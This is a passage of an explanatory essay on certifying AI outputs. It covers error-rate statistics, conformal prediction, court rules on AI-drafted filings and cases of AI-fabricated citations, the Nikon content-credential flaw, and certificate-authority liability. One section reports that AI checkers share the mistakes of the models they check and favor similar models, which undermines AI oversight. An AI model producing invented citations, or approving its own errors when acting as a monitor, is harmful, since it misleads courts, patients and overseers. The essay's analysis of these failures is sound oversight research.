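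Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The FTC declined, replying that the order already required adequate evidence, which could include such tests. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a requirement that Workado also post a statement of its supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order does not include that requirement. Workado must keep the evidence and the FTC can demand it, but customers may never see it.

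The FTC later set aside a 2024 order against another AI company, Rytr, partly because it considered the order an undue burden on AI innovation. It does not appear to have reopened its order against Workado. In the Rytr decision, the FTC refused to condemn a technology because someone might misuse it, whereas Workado's offence was making an unsupported claim about its own product. An issuer that prints an accuracy rate on its certificates is also making a claim about its own product.

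### How many outputs someone has to check

Pieces' advertised rate would have taken a great deal of work to prove. Suppose a fraction *p* of outputs contain a severe error, and errors occur independently of one another. The chance of checking *n* outputs and finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support "below *p*" at 95% confidence, the tester needs enough clean outputs to bring that chance down to 5%:

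*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

Supporting an error rate below one in 1,000, the rate Pieces guaranteed in 2023, requires checking about 3,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. A rate below one in 100,000 requires about 300,000. At five minutes each, checking 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years for one full-time clinician. If the clinician found one severe error, the number required would rise to about 474,000. If the clinician overlooked half the severe errors, finding none in 300,000 summaries would support only a rate below one in 50,000.

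Small samples support much weaker claims than people tend to assume. Leanpub's *Safety, Ethics and Compliance*, the sales page for a 2026 book on the statistics of AI assurance, gives the example of a reviewer who finds no problems in thirty outputs. That result is compatible with a failure rate of one in eleven, because a system that fails that often would still pass such a review about 6% of the time.

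A customer who wants to prove that an advertised rate is false needs statistics too. The hospital in the earlier example prints 50,000 discharge sheets a year. At one severe error per 100,000 sheets, it should see about one every two years. If that rate were true, the chance of three or more in one year would be only about 1.4%, so the hospital would have a reasonable case against the vendor. The patient with one wrong sheet doesn't have a case of this kind, because a rate of one in 100,000 allows for an occasional error like the one on his sheet.

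### From the checker's accuracy to the sheet in hand

The nurse who hands over a marked sheet wants to know how often marked sheets are wrong. That depends on both the checker's accuracy and the share of sheets that were wrong before the check. The table shows results for a checker that catches 95% of outputs that break the rule and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It covers a million outputs from a writer that breaks the rule 1% of the time and a million from one that breaks it 10% of the time.

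| | 1% break the rule | 10% break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that break the rule | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Of these, missed and certified | 500 | 5,000 |
| Sound outputs certified | 970,200 | 882,000 |
| All certificates | 970,700 | 887,000 |
| False clearances | about 1 in 1,940 | about 1 in 177 |

In general, if *b* is the share of outputs that break the rule, *m* the share of those that the checker misses and *f* the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags, then

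share of certificates that are wrong = *bm* / [*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

The checker is the same in both columns, but its certificates are eleven times as likely to be wrong in the second. An issuer therefore cannot measure the rate at one hospital and print it on another's sheets, or keep printing it after the chatbot's supplier changes the model. The issuer would also feel some pressure to loosen the check, because in the first column the checker withholds 29,300 outputs, and about two-thirds of them are sound.

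Even if correct, an error rate of 1 in 1,940 is an average across the whole batch. Sheets for patients on opioids may be wrong far more often than sheets for patients who had a mole removed, and the nurse knows which kind she is holding. The figure is also a statement about probability, like a credit rating, so one bad outcome does not make it false. A mark that reads "fewer than 1 in 1,900 of these sheets is wrong" is therefore much less useful to a patient suing over a false statement than one that reads "a pharmacist checked this sheet".

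### Conformal prediction

An issuer can also choose the checker's cut-off so that a stated error rate follows mathematically. Conformal prediction does this using past cases that experts have already labelled. For text from a language model, a common version scores each claim in an answer for confidence and deletes every claim below a cut-off. To set the cut-off, the issuer takes *n* past answers and finds, for each one, the lowest cut-off that would have removed all its false claims. It sorts these from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the error rate it will tolerate. With 99 past answers and an *α* of 10%, it uses the 90th. For the next answer, the guarantee is

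P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − *α*

If the new answer resembles the old ones, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. The issuer's cut-off is high enough for at least 90 of those places. This holds regardless of how the language model works or how good the confidence scores are, although the issuer has to delete more when the scores are poor.

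Deleting parts of an answer can damage it. In Koomullil's small example, the rules removed a drug but kept its dose frequency. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem with a method that maps how the steps of an argument depend on each other and keeps a step only if its supporting steps also survive. On mathematical problems, the method reached 90% correctness under this stricter standard while keeping at least 80% of the original claims.

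The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new version of the chatbot or a new cancer ward can break that assumption. Workado's 98.3% accuracy figure is a simple example of this problem, although Workado did not use conformal prediction. The figure came from tests on academic abstracts, but customers used the product on marketing copy.

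Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over patients. Suppose nine in ten patients go home without opioids and their sheets are wholly correct 95% of the time. The hospital then meets a 90% target overall even if the sheets for opioid patients are wholly correct only 45% of the time. It could set a separate cut-off for opioid patients if it had enough labelled cases, but that guarantee would still average over people with different doses, ages and other illnesses. The guarantee also averages over the sets of past cases the issuer might have drawn. With 99 cases, the true rate would typically be within a few percentage points of 90%.

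A buyer should also ask how the issuer counts empty answers. If the filter removes every claim from an answer, the answer contains nothing false and so counts as a success. Suppose the filter empties 20 of every 100 answers, and 10 of the other 80 contain a false claim. The issuer has met its 90% target, but one in eight of the non-empty answers contains a false claim.

### When the checker makes the writer's mistakes

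The 95% catch rate in the table is plausible only if the checker can detect errors that the writer could not. Many checkers are language models, often the same model with different instructions. If the model wrongly learned from its training data that a certain painkiller does not affect driving, it may write that on the sheet and then approve it. Running the check three times would not help much, because the same error would affect all three results.

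Models from different companies share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favor models similar to themselves.

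Some of this agreement would occur even between entirely separate models, because some wrong answers are more likely than others. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a warning that "excess" agreement depends on the baseline the researcher chooses. The cause of the agreement hardly matters to an issuer, because the error goes undetected either way.

Suppose a checker answers each question itself and certifies the writer's answer if the two match. Suppose also that when the writer is wrong, the checker is wrong half the time, and makes the same mistake in 60% of those cases. It then certifies 30% of the bad answers instead of the 5% in the table. If 1% of outputs break the rule and the checker still wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, about 1 certificate in 324 is wrong, compared with 1 in 1,940 before.

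Shared mistakes can also make a published rate look better than it is, because an issuer that measures its failures with a similar model will not count the ones that both models miss. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, models the effect on someone trying to prove a failure afterwards:

*θ*eff = *θ*₀(1 − *ξκ*)

Here *θ*₀ is the chance of establishing a failure when the writer and checker share no model, *ξ* measures how heavily they rely on the same model, and *κ* is the proportion of AI errors they share. With invented values of 90% for *θ*₀, 1 for *ξ* and 50% for *κ*, the chance falls to 45%. The formula is an assumption of Bauer's model, not a measurement, but it suggests that if lawyers use the model that approved the hospital's old sheets to search them for errors, they may find few.

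In Bauer's model, the problem nearly disappears if the check is deterministic, meaning that it follows fixed rules and always gives the same result for the same input. For example, a program might look up each prescribed drug in a table of driving warnings and withhold any sheet that lacks a required one. It can fail if the table is out of date or the patient's record is incomplete, but a chatbot's claim that the drug is harmless won't affect the result.

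## Lawyers who must vouch for AI-written court filings

A program that looks things up in a fixed list would also catch many of the errors AI systems make in legal documents, because it could check whether a cited case exists. But courts still rely mainly on the signature of a person who answers for the document. That signature already works as an output certificate for every AI-assisted filing. The lawyer who signs is the issuer, and the judge and the opposing side are the relying parties.

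In American federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 11*, requires a lawyer to sign every paper filed, or the party to sign if they have no lawyer. Under part (b), whoever presents the paper certifies, among other things, that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing that law. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

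The signer therefore does not certify that every statement is true. A lawyer who carefully reads a difficult judgment but misunderstands it has probably complied with the rule, even if her argument is wrong. If she cites a judgment she never opened and it turns out not to exist, she cannot show that she made any inquiry.

An earlier version of Rule 11 called the signature "a certificate by the signer", according to Justia's summary of *Business Guides*, a 1991 Supreme Court case. The court treated the signer's responsibility as personal and impossible to delegate. Since 1993 the signer's firm has normally shared the liability, but the signer still can't avoid it by blaming a colleague. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without considering what their signature means.

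### Extra certificates for AI

The first widely reported AI case was *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in New York. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers filed a brief citing seven cases that ChatGPT had invented. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) points out that one of the invented decisions listed a real judge, Elrod's colleague Patrick Higginbotham. One lawyer had done the research and another had signed the brief. When the court demanded copies of the cases, the lawyer who had done the research asked ChatGPT to summarise them. The court found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

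Some judges required more than Rule 11 does. On 30 May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, became the first to order filers to certify whether generative AI would draft any part of their documents, according to Ropes & Gray's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* (2023). Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* reports 23 standing orders on AI by February 2024, issued by about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal trial judges.

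There seems to be no reliable count for late 2026 of federal judges who require disclosure or certification. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* found only a handful of new federal orders in 2025. Legal AI Governance's *AI Court Disclosure and Certification Templates*, an unsigned web page, puts the number of judges at more than 300. That would be nearly a fifth of the judges in Law360's earlier count, but the page is weak evidence.

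State courts have added requirements too. Florida's rules now require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes similar proposals in California and Texas.

Florida's Eleventh Judicial Circuit, the state trial court for Miami, has had its own certificate since January 2026. Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings* quotes the wording. Anyone who used generative AI on a filing must disclose it, certify that the facts, law and citations in the filing "have been independently reviewed and verified for accuracy", and take "full responsibility for the contents of this filing".

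This promises more than Rule 11 requires, because it says that somebody checked everything and found it accurate. But it doesn't say who checked, so a lawyer could sign it on a junior's word. It also applies only if someone used AI, so a lawyer who doesn't know that a junior used it will leave the certificate off.

Opponents argue that lawyers already have this duty. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, once proposed that filers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the text it generated. In many of the thirteen comments the court received, people objected that Rule 11 and similar rules already required accuracy. The court dropped the idea and posted a reminder on its website instead. In *Fletcher*, Elrod still considers the existing rules adequate but concedes that the problem is getting worse.

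*Fletcher* concerned a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The only lawyer who signed it blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges searched the summaries on the free sites she named and did not find the quotations. They concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief and that she had not checked it. They fined her $2,500 and said they would probably have been more lenient if she had been frank.

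### Who had relied on whom

English courts can discipline lawyers who break their professional duties, although England has no Rule 11. The High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) deals with two such cases.

In one case, Frederick Ayinde was suing a London council for failing to house him while it reviewed a decision on his homelessness. The barrister who drafted his case for the court was still a trainee. She signed a document that cited five non-existent cases and said the council had to house him, although the statute says only that it "may". The law centre that had hired her did not check barristers' citations. When the council's solicitor reported that the cases did not exist, the barrister drafted a reply dismissing the errors as cosmetic. The law centre's chief executive, a solicitor, had "I" changed to "we" in the reply and then approved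 it.

A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The High Court later found grounds to start contempt proceedings against the barrister, because she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and then untruthfully denied it in a signed statement. It decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her supervision, but it referred her to her regulator. It also referred the law centre's chief executive, who had done too little after the council's warning. It cleared the paralegal who had sent the reply on his instructions.

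The barrister argued that genuine cases supported the same legal principles, and the court heard a comparison with a mislabelled tin that contains the right product. The court said this "entirely misses the point". A judge uses a citation to check an argument, so an invented citation is a fault even if the argument is sound.

In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun sued a Qatari bank and a related company for £89.4 million. He did legal research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it in a witness statement without checking it. Of the 45 citations given to the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One of the fakes carried the name of the judge dealing with the matter. A barrister also saw the papers and did not point out the fakes. The High Court called it "extraordinary" that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research. It referred the solicitor and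 his firm to their regulator but found no contempt, because the solicitor had not known that the cases were false.

A year later, a California immigration firm tried to blame its staff. According to *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, the firm had unlicensed law graduates write its briefs. It said it banned AI and told the graduates to check their citations, and its lawyers did not normally check them again. One brief cited two non-existent cases and attributed quotations to real cases that did not contain them. The government's lawyers did not flag the problem, but a lawyer at the firm found the two fake cases while preparing to argue the appeal. The colleague who had signed the brief then told the court that the two citations were typographical errors and offered replacements that did not support the argument.

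The court held that the violation occurs when a lawyer signs and files a brief, however it was drafted, so the ban on AI was no defence. It held the signer alone responsible for the contents of the briefs. It faulted his colleague for misleading the judges by denying three times that anyone had used AI before conceding that it was possible. Each had to pay $2,500, and neither may practise before the court for six months. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also include a statement with each filing, under penalty of perjury. The statement must disclose any use of AI, name the tool, and certify that the signer has personally reviewed the filing and that all citations and quotations "refer to existing authority".

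Unlike Florida's certificate, this one identifies who did the checking. But it covers less than the duty the court describes in the same order, which is to read every cited case and make sure it supports the argument. For example, the signer had cited a case as a ruling on translation errors, but the case was about a motion filed too late. That citation refers to existing authority. The court expects such inaccuracies to become more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader can find them only by studying the source.

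A lawyer cannot rely on a tool's reputation either. Magesh and colleagues, whose research the Ninth Circuit cites, found that specialist legal tools from Westlaw and Lexis gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions in 2024. Newer versions may do better. But in *Farris*, an April 2026 decision described by the legal-data company Vaquill (2026), a lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. The appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted suppliers.

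### What the signature achieves

The signature on a court filing establishes in advance who is responsible for it, which Koomullil's cards do not do. If a pharmacist signed discharge sheets on the same terms, she could not defend herself by blaming the chatbot, its vendor or the colleague who had promised to check the sheets.

A court can also punish a careless signer even if the carelessness did no harm. The immigrants in *LNU* won their appeal despite the brief, but the court still disciplined both lawyers. The fines went to the court, however, and a client who loses because of an invented case would normally have to bring a separate claim against the lawyer. Requiring a signature therefore does more to deter carelessness than to compensate clients harmed by it.

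A lawyer who accepts responsibility for a faulty brief isn't always fined. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach over false authorities in one brief, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two and spared the third, who had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for it.

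Mistakes are easier to catch in court filings than in hospital documents, because each filing goes to an opponent with a reason to look for them, and most judgments are public. No opponent checks a patient's discharge sheet, and the patient lacks the expertise to check it. This protection can fail even in court, as it did in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, described in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Both sides filed briefs with citations that AI had invented, and in June 2026 the judge removed all four lawyers from the case.

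### Whether the threat of sanctions works

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known record of these failures, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. As an exception, it also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation.

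The database held 116 cases in May 2025. That month, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Willison (2025) described his earlier hope that *Mata* would deter lawyers as naive. By 10 October 2026 the database held 2,184 cases, of which 1,492 were American. Vaquill downloaded the data and found that 885 of the American entries concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, with 361 already for 2026.

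Many judges have concluded that mild penalties do not deter lawyers, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that courts have imposed heavier ones as a result. The paper also criticises sanctions as reactive and uneven. Some lawyers reoffend. Months before the *Fletcher* brief, a magistrate judge found that the same lawyer had acted recklessly in another case, and the lawyer swore that her firm was reinforcing its standards.

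The fines may be too small to change lawyers' behaviour much. The median is $3,000 across the 158 American lawyer entries that record a sum, counting both fines and awards of legal fees. Suppose reading every case cited in a brief takes five hours, worth $1,500. A lawyer who cared only about money would then skip the reading unless at least half of the unread briefs led to a $3,000 fine. Losing the right to practise would cost a lawyer far more, but only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction.

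The count still does not show that lawyers have become more careless, because nobody knows how many filings they write with AI. Lawyers' entries rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. If three times as many filings used AI, and courts were five times as likely to notice a fake and write about it, the count would have risen that much even if the same share of AI-assisted filings contained fakes. Lee (2026) gives a similar warning in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* about his own collection, which reached 100 entries in October. People representing themselves account for 64% of those entries. They have no licence to lose, so their mistakes are little evidence of how well professional discipline works.

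The rise among American lawyers has also slowed. At the pace of roughly its first nine months, 2026 would end with about 465 entries, a little over twice the total for 2025. Sanctions may be starting to work, although late additions could raise the figure. Better AI models do not clearly explain the slowdown. *Commit or Abstain?* cites tests of eight generations of ChatGPT models. The rate of invented citations did not fall consistently in those tests, and GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, did worse than the best model from mid-2024.

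A better test would compare courts that require an AI certificate with similar courts that rely on the lawyer's ordinary signature. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so it is unclear whether Florida's extra certificate prevents any errors that the Fifth Circuit's reminder does not.

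## Certificates issued in bulk by machines: Nikon photographs and website security

A lawyer signs one brief at a time, so a careless signature usually affects one case. Cameras and website security companies sign automatically, without a person checking each item first. An issuer that certified every answer from a busy chatbot would have to do the same. A fault in such a system can attach false statements to many items before anyone notices.

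### What a signed photograph asserts

A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a photograph, a camera computes a hash of the file and uses its private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the file and the key, and the check fails if someone has changed even a single pixel since the signing.

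The check does not reveal who holds the private key. For that, the recipient needs a signing certificate, a small file that gives the holder's identity and public key, a serial number and the name of the issuing authority. The authority vouches for the holder's identity and public key by signing the file with its own key. Unlike an output certificate, a signing certificate only identifies the holder of a key and does not certify anything the holder signs with it.

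A content credential is much closer to an output certificate. It is a signed record of an image's origin and edits, attached to the image. Camera makers and software companies build these records to a shared standard, C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When Nikon (2025) added credentials to its Z6III camera, it said that users could prove that a photo "was taken with a Nikon camera". It also said that a record of later edits could prove that nobody had made misleading ones. This second claim goes too far, because a record can show that someone cropped a photo but not whether the crop is misleading.

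A credential also cannot show that the scene was what it seemed. A photographer can stage a scene, attach a false caption or photograph a picture on a screen. In heise online's *Photo news*, a columnist argues that photographing a screen does not defeat the system, because a credential can record who took the picture, when and where, and few people would believe a stranger's picture of the US president taken in a small German town. That argument works for a well-known agency photographer, but it requires the reader to trust the photographer as well as the signature.

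Newer products try to narrow the gap. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes an iPhone 18 Pro mode that signs image data as it leaves the sensor, and reports that developers raised the same problem of photographed screens. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can check whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image, but a scene staged with actors would still pass.

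### Nikon signs a flying pug

Nikon released the Z6III's signing feature in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. The feature was still officially in beta, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, but it was open to the public. Within days a user, Adam Horshack, showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. The camera could merge several exposures into one photograph, but it did not check that it had taken all of them. Horshack merged in a picture from a second Z6III that had no signing certificate, and the result passed verification on a public site.

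Horshack had not broken the cryptography. The signature correctly showed that the camera had produced the final file, but the camera had no way to verify the file's contents. In this first demonstration, Nikon's claim was literally true, because a Nikon camera had taken the picture. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September, eight days after the release, and suspended the service. Later that month it told users by email that it would revoke, or publicly withdraw, every signing certificate it had issued for the feature. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* quotes the email, in which Nikon warned that credentials on existing images "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

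This applied to honest photographers too. If someone had used the camera to document a protest, their true credential became worthless within weeks. Nikon probably had little choice, because a false credential passed the same checks as a genuine one. The email apologised to these early users, but the parts PetaPixel quotes offer them no compensation. They might also struggle to claim for breach of an express warranty, because anyone who bought the camera before the update was not relying on a promise about signing.

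Revocation did not stop the false credentials either. A camera lost its certificate only when its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, so a dishonest owner could stay offline and keep signing. Nikon switched off its own verification service, but other verification sites still accepted the images. The standard's software can check whether a certificate has been revoked, but the available tools did so only if the user asked. When Horshack forced the check, his false images failed. He thought Nikon had done all it could and asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic.

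The heise columnist thought the actual damage was probably minor because few people used content credentials yet. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported on 25 August that the service was still disabled, and Nikon does not appear to have resumed it since.

### What the authorities behind websites promise

Websites have used signing certificates for much longer. When a customer opens her bank's website, the bank's server sends a certificate linking the site's address to a public key. Her browser checks that the certificate comes from a company it trusts, called a certificate authority, and then sets up an encrypted connection. The bank is the authority's client, and the customer is the relying party.

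The CA/Browser Forum, a trade body of certificate authorities and browser makers, writes the minimum rules, called the Baseline Requirements. According to *About the Baseline Requirements*, an authority issuing the most basic certificate must confirm that the applicant had registered or controlled the web address on the date of issue, which it can do with an automated message. For a certificate that also names an organisation, it must check the name and address against reliable records and confirm that the organisation made the request. The rules do not require it to find out whether the organisation is honest, so a fraudster who registers an address resembling a bank's can get a correct certificate for it.

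These rules determine what an authority checks, but its promises to the customer depend largely on its own terms. In its *Relying Party Agreement*, the authority Sectigo warrants only that it "exercised reasonable care in following the validation process", so it has kept its promise even if it certified an impostor, provided it took that care. SSL.com makes much the same promise in its *Relying Party Warranty*, and pays only for losses that its own negligence directly caused in fraudulent online card transactions.

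Sectigo also limits the amount. The table gives four examples from its price range.

| Sectigo certificate | Most it pays on one transaction | Most it pays on one certificate |
|---|---|---|
| PositiveSSL, which verifies only the web address | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| InstantSSL, which also verifies the organisation | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| EnterpriseSSL Pro with extended checks | $10,000 | $2,000,000 |
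| Document signing | $0 | $0 |

The certificate for signing documents, the nearest of these to a mark on a discharge sheet, carries no cover at all.

Few customers could satisfy the conditions for a payout. The customer must have read and accepted the agreement and Sectigo's separate statement of its practices before relying on the certificate, and must have checked that Sectigo had not revoked it. The transaction must have been with a licensed financial institution, which seems to rule out ordinary online shops. She must first dispute the charge with her bank, and Sectigo deducts whatever she gets back. Sectigo also excludes losses caused by illegal acts of the certificate's holder, which might include losses caused by a fraudster who tricked Sectigo into issuing the certificate. She also agrees to indemnify Sectigo if someone else sues it because she failed to check a certificate.

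The customer must also claim within 30 days of when she knew or should have known of the fraud, and while the certificate is still valid. Once Sectigo learns that a certificate is false, it ought to revoke it at once to protect other people, but revocation ends the certificate's validity and therefore the period for claims. A customer who discovers the fraud because of the revocation is too late to claim.

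In February 2018, the security researcher Helme reported in *Do SSL warranties protect you as much as rocks keep tigers away* that he could not find a documented payout on any SSL warranty. He asked the certificate authorities to publish how many claims they had paid, but there still seems to be no public record of a payout. Authorities could have settled claims privately, but Helme gives good reasons to expect very few claims. A victim sees a normal website and has no reason to suspect the certificate. To prove the cause, she would need a copy of the certificate and a record of her internet traffic. Her card company will usually refund her anyway.

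He also points out that the warranty a website owner pays for does not protect the owner. If an impostor obtains a second certificate for the same address, any claim has to be made under the second certificate's warranty, and that certificate may come from another authority that offers none.

### DigiNotar and 300,000 addresses

A false certificate can also cause losses that no such warranty covers. In the summer of 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that issued certificates for ordinary websites and for the Dutch government. DigiNotar hired the security firm Fox-IT to investigate. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), by Fox-IT's chief executive, lists 531 false certificates for sites including Google, Facebook, Skype and the CIA. With one of these and control over part of the network, an attacker could pose as the real site without triggering a browser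 warning.

DigiNotar noticed 128 false certificates on 19 July during a routine check and revoked them at once. It found and revoked more over the next ten days. But it missed one for Google that the intruders had created on 10 July, because its system held no record of that certificate's serial number. Somebody began using the certificate heavily in Iran on 4 August. It was discovered at the end of the month, after Google's Chrome browser warned an Iranian user, who posted about the warning on a Google forum. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August.

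By then DigiNotar's server had received queries about whether the certificate was still valid from about 300,000 internet addresses, over 99% of them in Iran. The server would normally have returned "good" for any serial number that DigiNotar had not revoked, including one it had never recorded. On 1 September DigiNotar changed the server to return "revoked" for every serial number it had no record of.

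Revoking the false certificate could not restore users' privacy. Prins warned that the attackers might have read people's email and copied their login cookies, small files that keep a user logged in. An attacker with a copied cookie could still get into the mailbox after the certificate stopped working and use it to reset the victim's passwords on other sites. Prins advised every user in Iran to log out and back in, and preferably to change their passwords.

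Sectigo would pay these users nothing under its present terms, because they lost privacy rather than money in a bank transaction. Even if all 300,000 had lost money, Sectigo's highest limit of $2 million would come to less than $7 per address.

Browser makers stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, including the genuine ones. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* describes the authority as effectively out of business by early September. Its government clients suffered too, although Prins had no proof that the intruders had made false government certificates. He could not rule it out because two serial numbers on the relevant server did not match any known certificate.

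Revocation has other weaknesses. Helme complained in 2018 that browsers either didn't check whether a certificate had been revoked or accepted it when they got no answer. An attacker who controls the victim's connection can block the answer. Shorter lifetimes make this check less necessary, since an expired certificate fails without anyone revoking it. But heavy use of the false Google certificate began 25 days after the intruders created it, so even a one-month lifetime would have left Google's users in Iran exposed for several days.

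### Browsers as enforcers

Browser makers can hurt a certificate authority more than customers with small claims can, because an authority has little to sell once Chrome stops accepting its certificates. The Baseline Requirements bind an authority only once browser makers adopt and enforce them, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*.

In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large American authority. In Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), the Chrome security team cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. The team did not accuse Entrust of letting in an intruder, as DigiNotar had, or name anyone who had lost money. Google's *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* dismissed Entrust's latest commitments as too similar to earlier ones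 that had failed. Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, replied that the events had "no security implications" and that customers' certificates were secure, according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*.

Chrome stopped trusting Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024. Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, set cut-off dates later that month, according to DigiCert, a competing authority. Certificates issued before the cut-off kept working, so Entrust's clients had time to switch to another authority. This kind of cut-off makes sense only if the older certificates can still be trusted. Nikon could not say that about its own certificates, so its photographers had no such protection.

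Google has since used the same sanction against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. In a 2025 post, also titled *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, it withdrew trust from certificates they issued after 31 July 2025, again citing a pattern of failures. Incidents in 2026 appear to have been more technical. On 21 August Chrome's team told the Japanese authority SECOM that one of its certificates had extended Chrome's trust, without permission, to authorities run by another organisation. The Greek authority HARICA reported that it had issued certificates contrary to its own published policy (*Issuance of Server TLS Certificates with id-kp-clientAuth KeyPurposeID against CP/CPS*, 2026).

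Both authorities described their mistakes in public incident reports, as browser makers expect. This is a strength of the system because anyone deciding whether to trust an authority can check its record. But when a browser stops trusting an authority, it punishes the issuer without compensating anybody, as sanctions on lawyers do. Output certificates don't yet have an enforcer this powerful. A large hospital group or a liability insurer could become one by refusing certificates from issuers with a poor record.

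### Europe's presumption of negligence

European law gives the injured person more help. The European Union's eIDAS Regulation governs trust services, which include issuing certificates for electronic signatures and websites. Under Article 13, a provider is liable for damage it causes, intentionally or negligently, by failing to meet its obligations under the regulation. Anyone who suffers such damage may seek compensation, even if they have no contract with the provider or the damage is not financial.

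Who has to prove fault depends on whether the provider is qualified, meaning that it has passed an audit and obtained approval from a national supervisor. If a qualified provider breaks the regulation and someone suffers damage as a result, the law presumes that the provider acted negligently or intentionally unless it proves otherwise. If the provider is not qualified, the injured person must prove negligence or intent. The presumption helps claimants because most of the evidence about what went wrong is on the provider's own computers. They must still show that the provider broke an obligation and that the breach caused the damage.

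Providers can limit their liability by restricting what people may use the service for. Under Article 13(2), a provider is not liable for damage from use beyond a stated limit if it told its customers about the limit in advance and third parties could recognise the limit. The provider does not have to tell each relying party. Evrotrust, a qualified provider, says on its *Liability* page that it puts such limits in its terms and conditions. It gives a staff member's mistake in identifying a user as an example of an error for which it could be liable.

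The regulation also requires a qualified provider to have sufficient funds, suitable liability insurance or both, to help ensure that it can pay damages. An auditor must examine the provider at least every two years. Countries must set the maximum fine for a company that breaks the rules at no less than €5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 13 probably would not help the patient whose marked discharge sheet wrongly said he could drive. A trust service might certify that the hospital had sealed the sheet and that nobody had altered it since, and both statements would be true even though the driving advice was wrong. Lawmakers could extend the same approach to output certificates by presuming that an issuer was negligent when a marked sheet broke the stated rule. The rule about limits would also transfer easily, since an issuer could print "drug doses checked,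 driving advice not checked" beside its mark, where the nurse and the patient would both see it.

### A fault in the hospital's checker

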